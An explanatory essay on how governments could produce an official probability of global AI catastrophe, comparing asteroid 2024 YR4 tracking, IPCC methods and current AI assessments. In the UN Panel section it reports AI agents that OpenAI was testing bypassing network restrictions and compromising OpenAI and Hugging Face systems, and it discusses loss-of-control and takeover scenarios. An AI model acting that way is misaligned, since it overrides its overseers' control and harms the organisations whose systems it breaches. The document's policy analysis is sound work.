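# How an official estimate of global AI catastrophe risk could be produced

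## What an official estimate would have to provide

An official estimate of global AI catastrophe risk would be a probability, or a range of probabilities, that AI will kill a large share of humanity within a stated period. It would be published by a body that governments have mandated to produce it. No such estimate exists as of December 2026, and the expert panels that governments have appointed to assess AI have declined to give a number. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records, has a workable definition of the event. It defines a global AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period.

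Governments could get an estimate from a panel that reviews the literature and agrees on wording, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. They could also use a formal procedure to question selected experts, commission a technical agency to model how the harm would come about, run forecasting tournaments, or use prediction market prices. Demand for an estimate comes mostly from proposals to cap the risk directly.

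Most rules and treaty proposals for AI set limits on a proxy for risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposed agreements limit the computation used to train a model, with limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Older industries set limits on the probability of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of British nuclear plants, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

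Some authors have proposed similar limits on AI risk. In TIME in 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a treaty requiring developers to show that their model's risk of escaping human control was below, say, 0.002% a year. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI scenarios, includes a cap on the existential risk that each leading company may incur, such as 1% a month. If governments adopted such a limit together, it would be an acceptable-probability budget, an agreed ceiling on the probability of a global AI catastrophe over a stated period.

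A cap on global warming works because thermometers show how much warming has already happened. AI risk has no comparable measurement, and the same cap could require no change or drastic cuts depending on the current level of risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) adds monthly hazards up to a total H and calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%. The AI Futures Project's worked example has a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover over an 18-month race at full speed, which is a hazard of about 7.7% a month. Limiting each of three companies to 1% a month would then require the industry to cut its hazard by more than half.

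In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, by contrast, the median expert gave a global AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 even if AI progress is rapid. That is about 0.02% a month, and at that level the cap would constrain nobody. The two events differ, since an AI takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but that can hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold. Enforcement runs into the same problem, because a regulator enforcing a risk ceiling has to observe the hazard itself, as Gan notes, while an inspector enforcing a limit on computation has to see how a company uses its chips.

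### What the figure has to specify

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes using forecast probabilities to trigger regulation, and lists what each forecast must specify so that it can be settled. Its example is a disaster involving a future OpenAI model. The forecast must state the condition (the company releases the model before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards), the event and its severity (a biological incident that kills at least a million people), the deadline (June 2029), the geographical scope (anywhere) and the model's causal role (at least a substantial contributing factor). If any of these is missing, two people can accept the same probability but disagree about what it means.

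The event is hard to define because, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, a takeover would happen in many steps with no obvious place to draw the line. "More than a billion people are dead" is clear, but by then governments may have lost the power to intervene. "The chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own datacentre" comes early enough to be useful, but governments would find it much harder to agree on. The 10% mortality definition is also clear, since deaths can be counted, but it has the same problem of coming late.

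Defining "caused by AI" matters nearly as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and the chance of one caused by AI at 10%. Some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the non-AI routes were substantial risks in their own right. Without a definition, an official estimate would average together answers based on these different views.

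An official estimate would also have to state its assumptions about AI progress. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the survey's median expert puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, those estimates rise to 1% and 10%. Readers of a single unconditional figure couldn't see what it assumes about which scenario will occur, and that assumption is disputed.

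An official estimate would have to specify which policies it assumes. A forecaster who expects governments to step in after a first disaster will give a lower number, and some of the survey's respondents did expect warning events to trigger protective measures before deaths reached 10%. If governments took the low number as a reason to wait, the intervention it assumed would become less likely. An official body would therefore need at least two figures, one for present policy and one with the agreement in force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a version of this, in which signatories ask an expert council for the probability of, for example, human extinction over 25 years of unrestricted development, and compare the danger with and without the agreement when they decide whether to end it. More generally, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the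 research organisation RAND observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. Estimates of a policy's effect are also the hardest to make because, as Abaluck warns, they depend heavily on the policy's details.

### Belief, calibration and resolution

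The probability of an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person, or a group following some rule, expects the event given what they know. No one can calculate it by dividing the number of past AI catastrophes by the number of years. Astronomers use probability in the same way when they give an asteroid a 3% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid either is or is not on course to hit, and the 3% describes their uncertainty about its path.

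Degrees of belief can still be judged by their calibration. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred different events, about ten of them should happen. Testing this requires many questions that have been resolved, meaning that their outcomes are known, so an estimate for the catastrophe itself can't be tested this way. Suppose one body estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe over five years, another estimates 20%, and five years pass without a catastrophe. That outcome had a 99% chance under the first estimate and an 80% chance under the second, so it favours the lower estimate by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would come too late to be useful.

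Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Abaluck proposes having the same forecasters answer questions that resolve often, such as when a company will release a model, how an unreleased model will score on a test, or whether a security incident short of disaster will occur. Good calibration on these questions would be evidence of skill, but it would not show whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event.

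### Where the authority would come from

Governments will not accept an estimate, however well specified, without a reason to defer to whoever produced it. There are three kinds of reason. The first is technical competence, meaning that the producers know the subject better than their readers and have a record that shows it. The second is a procedure fixed in advance. If the organisers choose the experts, the wording and the rule for combining answers before anyone has seen the results, nobody can pick the method that gives the answer they wanted. The AI Futures Project suggests averaging several assessors' estimates with the same weights for every company for this reason. The third is a mandate, meaning that governments asked for the figure and agreed beforehand who should supply it, which makes it harder for them to dismiss an unwelcome answer.

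An organization can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. The Forecasting Research Institute has a procedure for estimating the risk but no mandate to produce an official estimate. The Existential Risk Observatory would give the job to AI safety institutes, which already answer to governments. But Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as admitting that its tests of AI models cannot certify a system as safe.

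### An official probability that works: asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local region. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) describe the response in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*. Three centres run impact calculations: one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one at the European Space Agency (ESA), and an independent service called NEODyS. Right after the discovery was announced, all three published a possible impact on 22 December 2032. By late January the probability had passed 1%, and on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observers and modellers, issued its first official notice of a potential impact.

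The figures below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and, for 27 January and 23 February, from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Probability of Earth impact | New information |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | A month of observations |
| 18 February | 3.1% (peak) | First data after a week of bright moonlight |
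| 19 February | 1.5% | One more night |
| 20 February | 0.28% | One more night |
| 23 February | 0.004% | Further observations |

The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth rose to 3% and then fell to almost nothing. This is the usual pattern, though a layperson could take it for a mistake being corrected. Astronomers start with a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the probability is roughly the share of that stretch the Earth occupies. New observations shorten the stretch. While the Earth is still inside it, the probability rises, about doubling if the stretch halves. Once the stretch no longer includes the Earth, the probability falls to almost nothing. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) described the rise and fall as expected. The fall doesn't show that the 3% was an error,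 since about 97 in every 100 such cases should end that way.

The estimates were accepted in large part because orbital mechanics determines how far each new measurement moves the probability, which left the centres little to argue about. On 18 February ESA's figure was 2.8% and NASA's was 3.1%, and both remained public.

Observatories around the world also shared their measurements through a single clearing house, the Minor Planet Center. Micheli and colleagues describe how the network coordinated the large telescopes to avoid duplication, but kept some overlap so that no result depended on a single station. They also rechecked the discovery images, remeasured other early ones and found an older detection in the archives.

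The risk estimate was corrected quickly, and updates continued after news coverage stopped. When the asteroid faded from view, it still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that James Webb Space Telescope observations have since ruled out an impact.

The network also had a procedure and a mandate before the asteroid appeared. It had agreed to warn of any object larger than about 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact, and the UN General Assembly had welcomed the network's creation in 2015.

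AI has no counterpart to the orbital model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. There is plenty of evidence about AI, such as test scores, incidents and compute figures, but no agreed rule for how much each item should change the estimate. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

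Shared data is a lesser obstacle, because governments could compel AI companies, which hold much of the relevant information, to share it. According to the AI Futures Project, many of these companies have begun giving some of it to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a report on frontier risk. That report contains no quantitative estimates. Governments could also set a warning threshold and a mandate for AI, as they did for asteroids. But they cannot legislate a model that turns observations into a probability, and without one, an AI risk estimate could not be corrected the way the asteroid estimate was.

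### The figures already in circulation

Unofficial estimates are influencing the debate anyway. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and wrote of human extinction, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Fox Business also reported his caveat that the danger does not come from present models (*Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026).

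*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) set Hubinger's figure beside others. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These are estimates of different things, so their similarity does not show agreement. Hubinger specified an event and a period but gave only a minimum probability, and did not specify how fast AI would advance or what governments would do. Hinton's and Musk's figures appear without any period, and Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes far short of extinction.

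Policy documents also cite figures like these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, supports its case with Amodei's earlier estimate of 10–25% and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20%.

The AI Futures Project's 75% shows how quickly this can happen. The group offered the figure in August 2026 "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard it will be to make AI safe. By November, two economic models of AI regulation had adopted it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses 75% as the upper end of a range, also reports results for 25%, and presents its numbers as a scenario, not an estimate of catastrophe risk. Gan is just as open about the figure's source in the body of his paper. But his abstract, which is as far as many readers will get, compares policies by "8 percent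 catastrophe risk, against 75 at full speed", with only the phrase "in a calibrated scenario" as a warning.

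## How existing official assessments treat likelihood

Two international bodies assess AI risk for governments, and Britain and the United States have also considered AI in broader surveys of hazards. None of these assessments contains a probability of a global AI catastrophe. The same bodies and governments do publish numbers on other uncertain matters, including the speed of AI progress, economic growth and pandemics.

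### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025), was published in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series and has final responsibility for it. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel, and the British government provided the secretariat. But the writers had full discretion over the content, and governments do not approve the wording as they do for the IPCC's summaries.

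The 2025 edition deals with likelihood most directly in its section on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some consider it implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be severe. That description could cover probabilities from almost zero to well over half. It also leaves out how many experts hold each view, so readers can't tell where the middle of opinion lies.

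The list of contributors shows how widely experts disagree. The report's senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–20%, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. It is hard to think of a probability that both could accept, though both could accept a statement that experts disagree.

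The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the United States no longer nominated a member to it. This edition is narrower than the first, concentrating on risks from the most capable systems, and includes more numbers. Bengio explains in his foreword that the team used new work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD to give policymakers more specific forecasts and scenarios.

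One of the forecasts comes from a pilot study in which participants estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Estimates rose to 18% when participants assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues report both the 20% and the 8% without choosing between them.

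For AI progress as a whole, they use four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall to systems that match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks. They call all four plausible but give no probabilities. Any single estimate of catastrophe would need those probabilities, for example to combine the Forecasting Research Institute's separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress.

The 2026 edition gives no probability for loss of control or any other AI catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues state that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, and that policymakers must prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". The closest they come to explaining why they omit a figure is a list of evidence gaps, which includes a lack of detailed threat modelling (working out step by step how the harm would happen) and of estimates of how uncertain the relevant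 capabilities are.

Those gaps would make any figure less reliable, but the team published the forecasts about research speed despite similar ones. The same edition acknowledges that researchers have minimal empirical understanding of what happens when AI automates its own development. The team could also have cited existing catastrophe estimates, since the Forecasting Research Institute had published some in 2023. Leaving out an estimate also fits poorly with the purpose of the series. According to Bengio and colleagues, governments started it because a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions act in proportion to their "severity and likelihood".

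### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, and approved its 40 members in February 2026. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Members serve in a personal capacity and produce annual reports that may inform policy but not recommend it. Governments discuss policy in a separate new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

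While governments were still negotiating the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a working group on AI capabilities and risks, whose key objectives could include agreeing on a definition of risk and suggesting thresholds for evaluating it. A cap on the probability of catastrophe would need both. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Panel (2026) warns of "catastrophic outcomes" but does not specify how many deaths or how much damage would count as catastrophic.

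The resolution also limits the Panel to non-military matters. Its members take this to exclude the malicious use of chemical and biological technology, to the extent that it concerns the military. Any probability they published would therefore leave out some routes to a global catastrophe, such as a state using AI to build a biological weapon, or autonomous weapons escalating a war. A government could accept the Panel's science and still reject the figure as an estimate of the total risk. For a complete estimate, governments would have to widen the mandate or ask another body to assess the military risks.

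The preliminary report mostly describes how likelihood is changing. The Panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that using AI to write AI code makes loss of control more likely. It does not indicate how high the risk was to begin with, so these statements would fit an increase from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 10% to 20%. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story, summarised the message as there being no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is true whether the probability is one in a million or one in two.

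The Panel was much more willing to use numbers for the economy. It cites forecasts of AI's effects that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, whose median answer was that AI would contribute about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI progress is rapid. Researchers could use a similar survey, with similar conditional estimates, to ask about catastrophe.

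The Panel does not explain why it published one kind of forecast and not the other. Its examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions include the labour market, the environment and biological misuse by non-state groups, but not the probability of losing control of AI.

The co-chairs' remarks at the launch come closest to an explanation. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa described how 40 scientists from different backgrounds reached agreement: "You build toward the center." She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bengio emphasised how uncertain the future of AI is, noting that some researchers expect progress to stall and others expect it to continue exponentially. He argued that decisions should hold up in any plausible scenario. He also defended separating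 science from policy recommendations, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

Ressa's account helps explain why a text that 40 people had to agree on would leave out a disputed number. It also means that the missing number is not a sign that the risk is low. Bengio's argument for separating science from policy would still allow the Panel to publish a probability, because a probability is a claim about the world and the Panel's mandate forbids only recommendations. In practice, an estimate could be hard to separate from a recommendation. If a treaty capped the risk at 1%, for example, a Panel estimate of 2% would amount to telling governments to act. Neither body has adopted Bengio's personal estimate of 20%.

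In September 2026 the Panel examined an incident from earlier that year, in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel adds that it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that the AI systems will stay controllable.

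The brief thus doesn't support reading the incident as proof of coming disaster, or its containment as proof of safety. But it doesn't indicate how much the incident should change anyone's estimate. Unlike the astronomers tracking asteroid 2024 YR4, the Panel had no earlier figure to revise.

Without figures, official assessments are also hard to compare over time. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In the September press release, Bengio said that three conditions that could lead to it (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had come together in a real system. The February definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, while the Panel's requires only that they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. Readers can't tell how much of this apparently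 large change in seven months comes from new evidence and how much from the broader definition.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Panel can publish briefs on particular subjects before then, so its timetable would not prevent an earlier estimate.

### National assessments

Governments put probabilities on rare disasters when they plan for emergencies at home. The British government's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each hazard and places that scenario's likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, the bands cover a five-year period. The 2023 edition puts a pandemic in the 5–25% band. The register also gives a likelihood for a nationwide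 loss of electricity, which Britain has never had.

The register's 2023 edition gives AI no likelihood band of its own. It treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that the government tracks separately from the sudden events the register scores. This is partly reasonable, because the register needs a defined scenario and AI could worsen many of the existing ones. But a global AI catastrophe would also be an event, and someone could write a scenario for it.

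Existing estimates would be spread across most of the register's likelihood scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of 0.08% by 2030, for slow AI progress, would be in the lowest band. Its 1% estimate, for rapid progress, would be on the boundary between the second and third bands. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade is just over 5% in five years if the risk is constant, which would put it in the fourth band. The register's severity scale would also need changing, because its top category starts at about a thousand deaths.

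The House of Lords Library, which writes briefings for members of the British parliament, also describes which way the risk is moving but not how large it is. It cites the government's AI Security Institute as finding that some of the capabilities AI would need to evade human control are improving. It adds that experts disagree about when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant risk.

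In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress required an assessment that included expert estimates of the cumulative risk over 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It also asked for such estimates for individual threats where they were feasible and credible. Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND produced the assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), for the Department of Homeland Security. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

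For asteroids and supervolcanoes, Willis and colleagues could use physical records of how often such events happen. They gave no comparable probability for AI, whose risks they considered highly uncertain, and paid particular attention to how it could worsen other threats. The law requested probabilities but made an exception for estimates that were not feasible or credible, which allowed them to leave AI without an official figure.

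### Whether to publish a number at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, argue against using such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government needs grounds for expecting its citizens to accept a probability. In their view, insurers can cite past frequency and astronomers can cite a well-tested theory, but forecasters of human extinction from AI have only their own judgement.

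Some forecasters have earned trust by doing well on questions whose outcomes are now known. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this record is little evidence of skill at forecasting very unlikely events, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise mistakes about them. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability of an event is 0.01%, a forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of a hundred but will on average score only about 0.0001 worse than one who says 0.01%. That is the same penalty as for saying 51% when the truth is 50%, so a forecaster could exaggerate every such risk a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

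Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Sarma and colleagues at RAND object that a percentage alone is little help in choosing between actions, and this applies to an official figure too. People might also give an official figure more authority than it deserves, as the spread of the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% suggests.

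The forecasts published by official bodies give reason for caution. In the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the median expert expected AI to score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In July, the UN Panel put the top score at 88%, so AI had passed the 2030 forecast about four years early. But people can see this error and learn from it only because the experts gave numbers, since nobody can check whether a phrase like "varies greatly" was too high or too low.

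People who favour publishing a figure also argue that policy depends on probabilities even when none are published. A 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity amounts to about 8 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to about 80,000. When a government decides whether to pay for a costly precaution, it acts as though the probability is high or low, and outsiders cannot challenge that judgement if it is unstated.

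Narayanan and Kapoor's approach works well for incident reporting and independent testing, which cost little enough to be worthwhile at almost any plausible level of risk. It works less well for a worldwide limit on computing power or a halt to training, which could be worthwhile if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.01%. It doesn't work at all for an acceptable-probability budget, which requires comparing the current risk with a limit.

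An official body could still publish estimates without endorsing one. The 2026 edition already does this for the speed of AI research, giving separate medians for AI forecasting experts and superforecasters. A similar table for catastrophe would replace "varies greatly" with figures and show how much of the disagreement depends on the pace of AI progress. Collecting judgements would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that they lack a sound basis. The table also would not be enough to enforce a cap. If the published estimates ran from 0.1% to 20%, a company could cite the low end as evidence that it had met a 1% limit, and a regulator could cite the high end to dispute this.

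## Consensus assessment on the IPCC model

The IPCC, which partly inspired the UN Panel on AI, routinely publishes probabilities, and governments approve the text that contains the main ones. Its reports are consensus assessments of published research, and it does no climate research itself.

### From outline to approved summary

Under the IPCC's procedural rules (IPCC 2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where invited experts draft an outline. Member governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. For a report on AI, governments could use this stage to define the event, period and policy assumptions for a probability estimate. They could also leave the estimate out of the outline, which would make it hard for the authors to produce one later.

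Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected scientists who run each working group choose from these lists and may add other experts known for their publications. They must aim for a range of scientific views and a balance of regions, gender and IPCC experience. An AI panel chosen this way would include people who think the danger is large and others who think it is negligible.

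The authors then review the literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments, companies and research institutions if they check the quality themselves. Newspapers are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and the rules exclude blogs and social media altogether.

Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is finished. The authors must record in the report any scientifically valid view that they can't reconcile with the consensus.

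Finally, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the chapters behind it, meaning they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated each sentence. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), scientists can veto any change that departs from the scientific consensus, and governments are not supposed to reopen an approved summary in the UN climate negotiations. Governments do fight over the wording before they approve it, but approval makes the summary harder for them to disown. A treaty with an acceptable-probability budget would need a similar rule against reopening the estimate, or a government could agree to the cap and then dispute the estimate.

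### The 2010 uncertainty guidance

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave IPCC authors two ways to say how sure they are. One is confidence, a judgement about whether a finding is valid. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". These levels are not probabilities.

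The other is likelihood, which does. Its terms are calibrated language, fixed words that stand for probability ranges.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%.

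This scale would work badly for an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's two estimates for 2030 are 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress, which amount to at least 640,000 and 8 million expected deaths respectively. Both are "exceptionally unlikely" on the scale, although one is more than twelve times the other. The estimate for rapid progress by 2100 is 10%, which an author could call "very unlikely" even though it amounts to at least 80 million expected deaths. A minister who read only the words could easily be reassured.

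The scale is also too coarse at the low end to show whether a risk exceeds proposed caps. The Existential Risk Observatory's suggested limit of 0.002% a year and a risk a hundred times higher both fall in the "exceptionally unlikely" category. Climate scientists mostly use the scale to show whether an outcome is more likely than not, but decisions about catastrophes depend on differences between small probabilities.

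Mastrandrea and colleagues anticipated some of this and preferred a numerical range to verbal likelihood terms when authors had enough information to give one. They also warned that readers may interpret the same term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, and that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. An AI panel could follow their advice and give both the probability that a catastrophe will happen and the probability that it won't.

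A harder problem is that the guidance might not permit a number at all. Authors should state a probability only if they have high or very high confidence in it. If the processes behind a quantity are poorly known or can't be measured, they should give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. An AI panel today would therefore probably write "limited evidence, low agreement". A government would learn little more from that than from the International AI Safety Report's "varies greatly".

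But the same guidance encourages authors to report the tails of a distribution, with numbers where possible, because unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal if they are severe. It also allows them to base likelihoods on formal questioning of experts. A team could therefore cite the guidance to justify publishing a figure or, under the confidence requirement, to justify withholding one.

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes criticism that IPCC authors used the guidance's language inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. An AI panel would face the same difficulty with more at stake, because companies and governments would compare its wording with a legal limit.

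### A number withheld and then restored

The IPCC's treatment of equilibrium climate sensitivity shows how it handles disagreement among experts. This quantity is the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Governments' choices depend heavily on it, and nobody can measure it directly.

In the table below, the 2007 figures come from a summary by Common Dreams (2013), the 2013 figures from the IPCC's summary of the Fifth Assessment, and the 2021 figures from *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, the Sixth Assessment chapter by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues.

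| Assessment | Best estimate | Main range |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | 3 °C | 2–4.5 °C |
| Fifth (2013) | None | 1.5–4.5 °C |
| Sixth (2021) | 3 °C | 2.5–4 °C |

In 2013 the IPCC explained in a footnote that it could not give a best estimate of climate sensitivity because different studies and lines of evidence did not agree on a value. It still gave a range with high confidence, and judged a sensitivity below 1 °C extremely unlikely and one above 6 °C very unlikely. Pearce (2013), writing on the day of the release, said the reduced lower bound seemed to be slightly good news but found the missing best estimate more interesting.

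By 2021 scientists had worked out why the lines of evidence disagreed. Forster and colleagues report that better simulations and satellite observations had halved the uncertainty about how clouds respond to warming. The largest source of uncertainty had been low clouds over subtropical oceans, which turned out to amplify warming.

The other advance helped explain why estimates based on warming since the nineteenth century had come out low. Scientists now understood that the pattern of warming across the planet will change over the coming decades, and that clouds will then amplify the warming more. The past record could therefore set a firm lower limit but could not rule out high values. This understanding, together with updated measurements of past warming and of the heat the planet is absorbing, brought the earlier estimates into line with each other.

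Evidence from ancient climates provided another check. A study that formally combined the lines of evidence gave a likely range of 2.6–4.1 °C, close to the one the IPCC adopted, according to its researchers' account on Skeptical Science, a website about climate research. The newest climate models had a higher average sensitivity than the IPCC's best estimate, and some of the most sensitive ones fitted observed warming and ancient climates less well, so the IPCC did not simply average the models. The IPCC's very likely range was 2–5 °C, but it had only medium confidence in the upper limit and said that it could not rule out higher values.

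An AI panel could copy the IPCC's 2013 approach and publish a range without a best estimate, but the range would be much less useful. The top of the IPCC's range was three times the bottom, which a treaty negotiator could plan around. Published AI estimates run from roughly 0.1% to 20%, a factor of 200, even before anyone adjusts for the different events and periods they cover. A range that wide would not give a negotiator enough to plan around.

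The IPCC took eight years to restore its best estimate of climate sensitivity, and doing so depended on research that explained a specific disagreement. Climate scientists could also check estimates from physical models against thermometer records and evidence of ancient climates, which are largely separate sources of information. Estimates of AI catastrophe risk mostly come from the judgement of people who have read much the same material. A panel could combine those estimates, but it would have nothing independent to test them against.

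### Do consensus reports understate extremes?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists, if biased at all, tend to understate their conclusions, although climate sceptics have often accused the IPCC of exaggeration. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Fear of public attack may push scientists further the same way.

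Sea level is their clearest case. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 mm a year, but satellites measured 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice fell below the IPCC's worst-case scenario in 2007. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

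Some of the evidence in the list is weaker than it appears. Several of the reviews Brysse and colleagues cite use overlapping data, so they are not independent evidence. The IPCC's first report projected more warming than occurred, and its later temperature projections were roughly right. On hurricanes, its conclusions were slightly more forceful than those of a later expert review. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a small share of all climate projections, and that other explanations are possible, such as physical systems changing faster than models can simulate.

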